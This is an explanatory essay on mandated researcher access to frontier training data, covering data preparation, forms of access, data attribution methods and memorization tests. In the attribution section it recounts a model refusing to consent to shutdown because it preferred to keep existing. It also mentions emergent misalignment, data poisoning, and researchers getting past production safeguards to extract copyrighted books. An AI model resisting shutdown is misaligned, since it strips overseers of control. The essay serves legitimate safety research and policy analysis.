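# Should independent safety researchers have mandated access to frontier training data?

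## What is frontier training data, and what would mandated access mean?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Developers train them using software that adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model can reproduce the patterns in an enormous body of examples. These examples are the training data, and the full set from every stage of training is the training corpus. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other frontier companies each decide for themselves which outsiders may see their corpus.

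Mandated access is access that a developer must grant by law when set conditions are met, which would take part of the decision about access away from developers. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, urged policymakers to create a research access programme under an independent mediator. Developers ran the existing programmes themselves, and could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. The value of a legal right of access would depend a good deal on what a corpus contains.

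### From web pages to a finished model

Frontier developers publish little about how they prepare data, so the clearest view of the process comes from a smaller model, Olmo 3. Its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, made it an open-corpus model, meaning that the training corpus is published along with the weights. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of data preparation.

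In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a text. The team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and anything not in English. This removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. The team then deduplicated the rest. Removing exact copies eliminated 67% of the filtered documents, and two more passes, for near-copies and repeated boilerplate, left 9.7 billion documents, or 36.5 trillion bytes of text.

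The team chose the proportions of the data by experiment. A classifier sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The team then trained many tiny models on different recipes, scored each model, and used the scores to predict which recipe would work best. The chosen recipe had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. Within a topic, the team included the best pages several times. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. The final mix also included academic papers, code and mathematics, and came to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of 9.3 trillion. About three-quarters of the mix was web text.

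A short further stage, called midtraining, added 100 billion tokens aimed mainly at mathematics, code, question answering and reasoning. More than half of those tokens were synthetic, meaning software, mostly other AI models, generated them.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or decline them. Developers train it to do both with post-training data, which comes in several kinds. Example answers pair a prompt with a good response for the model to imitate. Preference data pairs a better response with a worse one, sometimes as rated by a person, and training pushes the model towards the better one. Reinforcement learning uses tasks that come without an example answer. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a checker or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.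 The score is called the reward signal, and the record of one attempt is called a rollout.

All this post-training data is small compared with the pretraining data. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Safety researchers may still find the post-training data more interesting, since it most directly affects how the finished model behaves. Companies also make or buy most of it.

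### How much data, and why there is no single file

The web text in Olmo 3's pool would fit on a few large hard drives. Frontier corpora are bigger, though it is hard to say by how much. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form, which has three size bands for text. The highest is "More than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) marks that band, along with those for more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI had marked the same text band for GPT-5.2 nine months earlier. Maynard, who maintains a dataset of these summaries, counted six of eleven models in the top band and noted that the bands often group very different models together.

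Ten trillion tokens is less than twice the size of the Olmo 3 mix, so the form would look the same for a frontier corpus double the size of Olmo's as for one twenty times its size. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this level of detail as a balance struck to protect developers' trade secrets. Other disclosures are no more exact. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives the size as "trillions of tokens", and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a "proprietary mix" of internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

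If a law obliged OpenAI to hand over the training data of GPT-6 Astra, somebody would first have to specify which data. OpenAI crawled the web for the model from about March 2013 to May 2026, and intends its single summary of the data to cover later releases of the model too. Google (2026) also uses one document to cover a whole family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Datasets that developers buy or borrow have different versions as well. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin that grades the summaries, objects in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders can't work out which pages were included. Even the Allen Institute, which has good reason to be exact, describes the training mixes it releases as reconstructions of what its training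 runs sampled.

Whether "training data" includes discarded material is a matter of definition. Fewer than 4% of the web documents that the Olmo team started with survived filtering and deduplication, and the final mix drew on only about a third of those. A researcher who wants to know if a filter worked as intended needs to see both what it kept and what it removed.

Some of the corpus also belongs to other people or is about them. OpenAI obtains non-public archives through partnerships and other private datasets from unnamed third parties, and contracts may well limit who else can see them. OpenAI also trains on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs, but users did not write those messages for outside researchers to read.

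Synthetic data raises a different problem because it comes from other models, which have their own training data. OpenAI generated some of Astra's synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and some with internal and third-party models that it doesn't name. Rollouts don't exist until training is under way, and a developer with no duty to keep them might not keep them all. A law requiring access to "the training data" would therefore need to specify the stage and the model version, say whether rejected data counts, and probably require developers to retain records before anyone asks for them.

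### Kinds of access and kinds of outsider

The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out the version that most later work builds on. With black-box access, an outsider can send the model inputs and read its outputs, as any customer can. With white-box access, the outsider can also examine the weights and the internal activity they produce, and can fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Grey-box access falls between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its methods, source code, documentation, internal test results and training data.

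Under this scheme, an outsider could hold all of a model's weights and still have no right to see any document the model was trained on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats white-box access as typically excluding training data. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists training data under outside-the-box access in one table and under white-box access in its glossary. This inconsistency is harmless in an academic paper, but if a statute promised "white-box access", lawyers would have to argue over whether that included the data.

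Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, or even basic documentation of how developers trained and deployed the model. Most evaluators work through the public interface that paying customers use.

Access to data also comes in several strengths, and the differences between them will matter more than the box labels.

- A public summary describes the kinds and sources of data and contains none of it. Anyone can read it. Nobody can use it to answer a question that the developer did not think of, or did not care to answer.
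- With developer-run queries, the outsider writes a question or a program, the developer runs it on the real corpus, and only the result comes back. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors receive mock data to build their tests on, then submit the finished tests for the real thing. The outsider has to know roughly what to look for, and has to trust that the developer ran the query on the whole corpus.
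- Inspection means reading the data itself, at the developer's offices or on machines the developer controls, and leaving without it. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors for on-site visits to nuclear facilities. Companies negotiating a merger do something similar with "clean rooms", closed environments where a few people may study confidential records. An inspector can stumble on something unexpected, which a query rarely allows.
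- A copy lets the researcher do anything, including training a fresh model on an altered corpus to see what changes. It also gives away the most. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts the general point, stronger access brings an outsider closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

Who gets access matters as much as how strong the access is. An independent safety researcher studies a model's risks but does not work for its developer or take direction from it. Harrington and Vermeulen also require not-for-profit work or a recognised public-interest mission. They distinguish "second party" research, which the developer authorises and facilitates, from fully independent "third party" research. Unlike other outsiders, researchers choose their own questions and may look for problems that no standard mentions yet.

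A third-party auditor has a narrower job. The auditor is engaged to check a developer against a standard, or to verify the developer's own claims, and produces a judgement that people without access can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work, with governments setting minimum standards, accrediting the auditors and punishing negligence. Their main reason is that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Another is to avoid concentrating oversight in a single institution.

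A regulator is a public authority that can demand information and penalise a refusal. In principle it could examine a corpus itself, but this would help researchers only if the law also let the regulator give them access. This is usually done through vetted researchers, whom a public authority approves to receive specified non-public data for a specified project. EU law already has such a procedure for the data of large online platforms.

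### The argument for a mandate

The case for mandated access is that some safety research cannot be done without the training data, and that developers will not supply the data voluntarily on adequate terms. If both claims are true, researchers will get what they need only if the law requires it.

For the first step, Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material earlier users had overlooked. They add that access to data helps researchers investigate data poisoning, where someone plants material in a corpus to make the resulting model misbehave. Ettinger and colleagues point out that research on reinforcement learning has mostly used models with published weights but undisclosed earlier training data. If that data already contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correct answers can appear to work as well as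 rewards for correct answers, and the experimenter can't find out why. These examples make a fair case that data access is useful, but they come from datasets and models that were at least partly open. The claim that access to frontier data is necessary is stronger, and it would be false if researchers could get the same answers from an open corpus like Olmo 3's or from deeper access to the frontier model itself.

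The evidence on the second step is clearer. Harrington and Vermeulen looked at six developers in 2024, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the leading ones gave no access to training data, for legal, reputational and competitive reasons. Brundage and colleagues found much the same at the start of 2026. Casper and colleagues expect this to continue, since developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to provide it. Past refusals are an imperfect guide to how companies would respond to pressure from customers, insurers or investors, so voluntary access could still improve. The terms would also matter, since a programme in which the developer picks the questions would not count for much.

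Both steps also have to hold for a particular form of access. A study that only needs to count how often a passage occurs in the corpus supports a right to submit queries, but not a right to a copy. Much of the disagreement over "access to training data" may arise because supporters and opponents picture different forms of it.

Mandated access has costs even if the two-step argument for it is sound. Developers treat the make-up of a corpus as a trade secret, and a detailed record of its contents could become evidence against them in copyright suits. The corpus contains personal information, some of it from private conversations. Wider access makes a leak more likely, and the data could help someone attack a model or find dangerous knowledge. Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may bar foreign nationals from some of the material.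 Someone would also have to pay for secure rooms, computing time and expert staff.

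## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its training data?

Data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a given model behaviour. It needs training data more obviously than most safety research does, so it is a good test of the claim that some research can't be done without that data.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examines a case at Anthropic in which a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, and wrote that it would prefer to go on existing and learning. The model could have copied this from a science-fiction story, generalised from thousands of passages in which people want to stay alive, or learned it from a few unusual examples. The response would be the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. A developer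 can delete a copied passage or a handful of bad examples, but that would do little to change a tendency supported by thousands of ordinary texts.

The same goes for a deceptive answer or instructions for making a weapon. Grosse and colleagues point out that any single output fits many explanations, from memorization to creative problem-solving, so it is hard to tell which is right by reading outputs alone.

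### Retraining, and a way to avoid it

The ideal test of whether a training example caused a behaviour, such as a refusal, is to retrain the model without that example and compare the two models. If the refusal disappears, the example was a cause of it. Testing every example this way takes one training run per example, which is infeasible for a corpus of billions of documents.

Randomness in training, as well as cost, makes it hard to trace a model's behaviour to its data. Two training runs on identical data can produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) holds both constant, so any difference between the models must come from the data. Redundancy is a harder problem. If fifty documents teach the same thing, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the fifty together caused the behaviour.

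Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, a number that is high when a model with weights θ predicts z badly. Training looks for the weights θ₀ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε. The best weights shift to θ(ε), which minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At a minimum the slope is zero, so:

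∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

This is how the weights respond to the example. A researcher wants to know how some behaviour f(θ) responds, such as the log-probability that the model gives a particular answer. The chain rule supplies the last step:

Influence of z on f = −∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

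The rightmost term, ∇L, is the gradient of the example's loss, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Training on the example pushes the weights the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how firmly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. Its inverse converts the push into a movement of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. ∇f is the gradient of the behaviour, and it converts that movement into a change in what the model does.

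Adding one more copy of the example corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting it to ε = −1/N, so deletion changes the behaviour by −1/N times the influence. Papers differ on the sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the minus sign because it defines influence as the effect that removing an example has on the loss.

A model with a single weight, θ, can illustrate the calculation. It predicts y = θx and is trained on four points, (1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 9), with a loss of half the squared error. All but the last point lie on the line y = 2x. The loss is lowest at θ = 3, so the trained model predicts 30 at x = 10. That prediction is the behaviour to trace to the training data.

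- The gradient of the behaviour is 10, since the prediction is 10θ.
- The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5.
- The gradient of the odd point's loss is x(θx − y) = 2 × (6 − 9) = −6.
- The odd point's influence is −10 × (1/2.5) × (−6) = 24.

Deleting the odd point should therefore change the prediction by −24/4 = −6, from 30 to 24. Retraining on the other three points gives a weight of 2 and a prediction of 20. The estimate has the right sign but is only 60% of the true change, because the method assumes small changes and removing one point in four is a large one. If each of the three good points appeared a hundred times, the formula would predict a drop of 0.164, against a true drop of 0.166.

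This calculation is much harder for a language model. Developers rarely train one all the way to a minimum, and many settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian may have no inverse. The Hessian also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with billions of weights it is too large to write down, let alone invert.

### Anthropic's 2023 study

Grosse and colleagues ran the method on language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model anyone had tried it on before was an image model with 300 million parameters. They did this by replacing the Hessian with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer of the network as independent of the others. They also left out the attention layers and studied only pretrained models with no post-training.

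The researchers could not search the whole corpus either. Computing a gradient for every training sequence would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would have had to do this again for every question. For most experiments they scanned about ten million sequences, sharing the gradient computations between questions. Sometimes they first used keyword overlap to pick 10,000 candidates.

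For the shutdown refusal, the most influential training sequences in the smallest model merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a passage of fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay, and another top sequence described a man close to death in a desert. The researchers concluded that role-playing of this kind was imitation rather than sophisticated planning. Influence was also spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% supplied between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question, and no single sequence came close to explaining an answer. Oddly, a text had almost no influence if its key phrases came in the reverse order from those in the question and answer.

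This would be reassuring about the shutdown refusal if the scores were right, but retraining the model to check them was too expensive for Grosse and colleagues. They instead compared their approximation with another quantity, roughly the effect of nudging the finished model towards an example while penalising any other change. The approximation matched that quantity well, but it remains unclear how close the quantity is to what would have happened if the model had been trained without the data.

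### Do the scores predict retraining?

Researchers now have a standard check for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, the linear datamodeling score. They remove random subsets of the data, retrain the model on the rest each time, and compare the actual changes in behaviour with those the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

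Early results were discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did badly on most of the tasks they tested. They blamed approximation errors, incomplete training and, more fundamentally, the lack of a reliable link between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does far better on small training runs. It works backwards through the run and calculates exactly how a slight change in an example's weight would have carried through every later update. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, and dropped random 1% subsets of the data, MAGIC scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC needs three to five times as much compute as the training run for every behaviour the researcher asks about, though *Data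 Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes ways to share that computation across many predictions.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on one task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. MAGIC scored 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC's calculation from a few saved checkpoints, scored 0.39. EK-FAC, the approximation Anthropic used in 2023, scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which needs less computation, scored 0.18.

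MAGIC's accuracy does not seem to carry over to pretraining. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to the whole run. The numbers in the calculation grew until nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. When the team capped the growth, MAGIC scored 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, too low to tell from chance. It did well over short stretches of training, scoring between 0.86 and 0.99 on four 100-step windows in a somewhat larger model. But it scored −0.08 on a 400-step window in the smaller model, whose full run had more than 30,000 steps.

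Lee and colleagues also compared runs that used the same blocks of text but different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The ranking of individual blocks in one run barely predicted their ranking in another, with correlations of 0.09 at most, but the ranking of broad families of data did carry over. When the team deleted the worked arithmetic examples partway through training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The kind of data that teaches a model a behaviour may therefore be stable across runs, which leaves some room for using open-corpus models as stand-ins. The specific documents responsible seem to differ from run to run, so a researcher would need the developer's own checkpoints to identify them.

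The models in these retraining tests are tiny by frontier standards. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger study at Google DeepMind, which used TrackStar to search all 160 billion tokens of an eight-billion-parameter model's training data. The team compressed the gradient of each passage to about 65,000 numbers and stored it for reuse in later searches. Even this corpus is less than 2% of the size that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra's text. Because retraining the model was not feasible, the team gave the finished model one extra training step on a high-scoring passage and measured whether the target answer became more likely. This tests the effect of adding a passage after training, which isn't quite the same as the effect of leaving it out of the original training data.

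Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained pairs of models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one model with all the sentences of a certain kind and one without, then tested whether influence functions could find the sentences that made the difference. Up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were of the right kind for one grammatical pattern, but at most 35% were for facts. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the method tends to return sentences that mention only Paris or only France. Such sentences may well have helped the model, so these aren't all errors, but the researchers warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame" or to removing the wrong data.

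Some of the weakness looks fixable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that its answers about them could come only from their documents. When they raised the number of documents per fact from one to fifty, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Plain keyword search did well throughout. Part of the problem is the usual loss, whose gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1, so the sentences that taught the fact have almost no gradient. Yu and colleagues removed that factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points.

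### Where attribution already helps with safety

The most useful safety results so far come from fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes behave harmfully in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) found that the gradients of the insecure-code examples pointed in similar directions to those of the harmful behaviour. The study then scored Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, against a set of unsafe responses and removed the 20% of examples that matched best. Models trained on the rest kept most of their abilities and were harder to jailbreak, with the success rate of one automated attack falling by up to 22%. Filtering with an AI judge worked less well.

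Many of the examples behind that improvement looked harmless. Some were records of software tools failing to run. A person reading the dataset would have had little reason to flag them, and a keyword search for dangerous topics would have missed them.

In a biosecurity test, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on text about hazardous biology, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential. The model's loss on a biosecurity exam rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed tokens at random. Behaviours such as deception have no single answer whose probability can be measured, so for these they have a second model score a batch of outputs for the behaviour and use those scores in place of f. *Concept Influence* (2026) states the same general requirement, that the behaviour be a differentiable function of the weights.

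Attribution is not dependable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of real changes to the data. Attribution works best on short training runs over small datasets, so it suits post-training data better than pretraining data. No study here shows that scores predict the effect of removing pretraining data in a model anywhere near frontier size. The evidence does not yet support demanding a whole pretraining corpus on the ground that researchers could then trace any behaviour to its source.

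### Searching for matching text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text the model has produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's open-corpus models. For the largest model, it searches the full training data, from pretraining to post-training, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The system is fast because its developers index the corpus beforehand. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. From each point in the model's answer, the software finds the longest run of words that also appears in the corpus. It keeps the runs that are long and made of unusual words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance. An answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on an ordinary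 server with no specialised AI chips. The server needs 40 terabytes of fast storage, but not the model's weights or any gradients.

This can settle the question of copying, at least for exact wording. If a dangerous recipe appears word for word in the corpus, a researcher can read the document and, for web pages, often find the address it came from. If no long passage matches, and the index is complete, the model did not copy the recipe verbatim. (Whether outsiders can measure memorization without the corpus is a separate matter.)

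A match does not show that a document caused the answer. The same phrase may appear in a thousand documents, and the model might have produced it without the one displayed. Liu and colleagues themselves say that users should not read the matches as having a causal effect on the answer. A document that did cause the answer may share hardly any words with it, as with the man in the desert and the shutdown refusal.

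Two later papers that used OLMoTrace show how much exact matching can miss. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's answers to moral dilemmas. Few of the words matched the training data, and of those that did, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) searched for the sources of computer code after renaming the variables. Each new name broke the match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source.

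Keyword search, which tolerates some rewording, is often better than gradient-based methods at finding the text that states a fact. Chang and colleagues saw this in their eight-billion-parameter model, where the passages that stated a fact were often not the ones that most affected the model's answer. Search is the better tool for checking whether the corpus contains instructions for making a toxin, but explaining why the model behaves deceptively requires a different method.

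### Could the model report its own sources?

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the tracing into the model. It gives each training dataset its own tag, a special token. Each training example appears in two versions, one with the ordinary question and answer and one with a debug token before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weighted loss on the tagged version, so the finished model answers normally unless someone adds the debug token, in which case it prints a dataset tag after its answer.

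The team tested this on two models with about eight billion parameters and five datasets, covering subjects such as medical advice and hazardous knowledge. The model printed the right tag for about 96% of questions it had not seen in training. The method also worked with reworded questions and with 199 separate tags for the invented authors in one dataset.

If this worked on frontier models, an outsider could ask where a behaviour came from without seeing any data, and most of the objections to access would weaken. But the test is weaker than it looks, because a tag counted as correct if it named the dataset that the test question was drawn from. That measures whether the model can recognise the kind of question, and a small separate classifier trained to sort answers by dataset did slightly better, at about 98%. The team did not remove a dataset and retrain to see if the behaviour went away.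 Recognising the kind of question would not reveal the cause in a case like emergent misalignment, where the harmful answers look nothing like the insecure code that caused them.

DebugLM also has practical limits. A developer can't add the tags to a model it has already trained, and the experiments tagged only datasets used after pretraining. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method would scale to millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could train a model to print false tags. DebugLM could give a researcher a useful lead, but it can't replace access to the data, because the developer decides what each tag covers and an outsider would have to check the tags against the corpus before relying on them.

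### What each method needs

| Method | Training data | Model | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A corpus the researcher can alter | The full training recipe | One training run per test |
| MAGIC | The examples, in their training order | Checkpoints and optimizer settings from the run | Three to five training runs per behaviour |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC, TrackStar) | Every example the researcher wants to score | Final weights, to compute gradients | For a whole corpus, about as much as pretraining |
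| OLMoTrace | The whole corpus, indexed | Only the model's answer | One server with a lot of fast storage |
| DebugLM | Dataset labels during training, none afterwards | A model trained with tags | Extra training for the developer, almost nothing for the user |

With access to the corpus alone, a researcher could search it, count things in it and, with enough money, train new models on altered versions. They could not estimate a document's influence on the original model, because that requires gradients and therefore the weights. If they had only the weights, they could score texts they already have but not discover which unknown documents matter. Even published weights are not enough for the most accurate methods. Quirke and colleagues note that when a developer releases only the final checkpoint, as with Llama and Qwen, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

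A law meant to support causal attribution would therefore have to cover the data, the weights and some checkpoints together, and somebody would have to pay for the computing. It might be enough for the developer to run the queries and hand over the highest-scoring examples. The researcher could then ask for a check like the one Lee and colleagues used, in which the developer removes some of those examples, repeats a short stretch of training, and reports whether the behaviour changed as predicted.

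## Can memorization be measured without the corpus?

A language model has memorized a passage if its weights store the passage well enough for the model to reproduce it. When a model's training data is public, a researcher can search it for text the model writes. Outsiders who study a frontier model can observe only its behaviour, which is enough to answer some questions about memorization but not others.

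Memorization is a safety problem partly because it can expose personal data, such as somebody's address, to strangers. A model that has memorized a protocol for making a toxin can also reproduce it intact, including steps it could not have worked out. Memorization also makes safety tests less reliable. If the corpus contained a published test's questions and approved answers, the model can pass by recalling them, and its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new request. Researchers call this benchmark contamination.

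### Extraction and membership inference

The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens from a document, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. A model can sometimes do this because the text is predictable, like a list of the days of the week. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for extractable memorization. The model must be more likely to produce the passage than comparable text that it can't have seen, by a wide enough margin to rule out predictability as the explanation. A person must also be almost certain to get the passage within a realistic number of attempts.

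Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training corpus, even if the model can't reproduce it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried this on commercial machine-learning services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so just learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal something private.

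A membership test gives each text a score, often based on how well the model predicts it, and flags texts that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of texts from the corpus that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of texts from outside the corpus that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random text from the corpus scores higher than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

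### Recovering whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others used as training data. Because they had the weights, they could calculate how likely a model was to continue a passage correctly without sampling its answers. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and counted a passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing its second half word for word. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gives every token a 90% probability would produce a run of 50 only 0.5% of the time.

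Most of the models memorized little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Its extraction rate on random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, but the passages it could reproduce covered 96.3% of the first Harry Potter book and almost all of *1984*. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the rest. It had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection. A model with a low average extraction rate can therefore have memorized a few texts almost entirely, and a researcher who tests only a handful of texts could easily miss them.

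The team also checked for false alarms by running the method on books published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended. It flagged only copyright notices and popular quotations, which were probably in the training data from other sources.

Commercial models are harder to test because their developers keep the weights private and add safeguards against copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, still recovered large parts of some books. In single runs on the first Harry Potter book, they got 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. A plain request worked on Gemini and Grok, but the team had to get past safeguards in the other two. Most of their attempts on eleven in-copyright books recovered no more than 10%. The team used different settings for each model, so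 the figures don't rank the models by risk. The team told the developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is hard to interpret. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, so an outsider can't tell whether it had memorized the rest. The difference matters for safety because safeguards can fail, and they offer no protection if somebody steals the weights. (It matters in copyright suits too.)

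Even without safeguards, an outsider who can only send prompts would see only a fraction of what a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues (2026) estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that a user could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. The least accessible passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. The 12.3% figure is the better measure of what the public might see, but failing to extract a text is not evidence that it was missing from the corpus.

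The estimate depended on finding comparable text that the model had not seen. For *The Hunger Games*, this was a later novel in the same series, with quotations from Edgar Allan Poe removed because the model would have seen them. Such a match isn't always available. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, there will be no new work by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as a comparison.

Short passages are especially risky evidence of memorization. The open-corpus model OLMo 2, given the start of Wikipedia passages from its training data, completed the next ten tokens correctly 7.54% of the time. For passages written after its training data ended, the rate was about 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was good prediction. With 50 tokens, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

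### Was this text in the corpus?

Most documents in a corpus leave no text that anyone could extract from the model, so outsiders would learn much more from a reliable test of whether a given document was in the corpus than from extraction. Nobody has built such a test for pretraining data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference under conditions about as favorable as possible in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They used LiRA, a method in which the researcher trains many reference models, each on a random half of the same pool of documents, so that about half of the models are trained on any given document. The researcher compares how well the two groups predict that document, then checks which group the target model resembles. The team trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one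 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models for most tests.

When the team trained the target model in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset of suitable size, the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.553 for the largest model, and 0.797 for a smaller model trained on the same data for ten passes. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most confidently in one model, 287 had not been in the training data. The team could not extract any of the other 713 from the model with meaningful probability, so a text can be correctly identified as training data without being at any real risk of leaking.

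An outsider could not run LiRA on a frontier model. Training even one reference model at that scale would cost too much, and the method needs samples from the developer's own pool of data.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 other methods on four sizes of OLMo 2. Two methods reached the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, compares how well the model predicts a text with how much an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other kinds of data. When the texts from inside and outside the corpus differed systematically, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a test that seems to work well may just be detecting that one set of texts is newer than the other.

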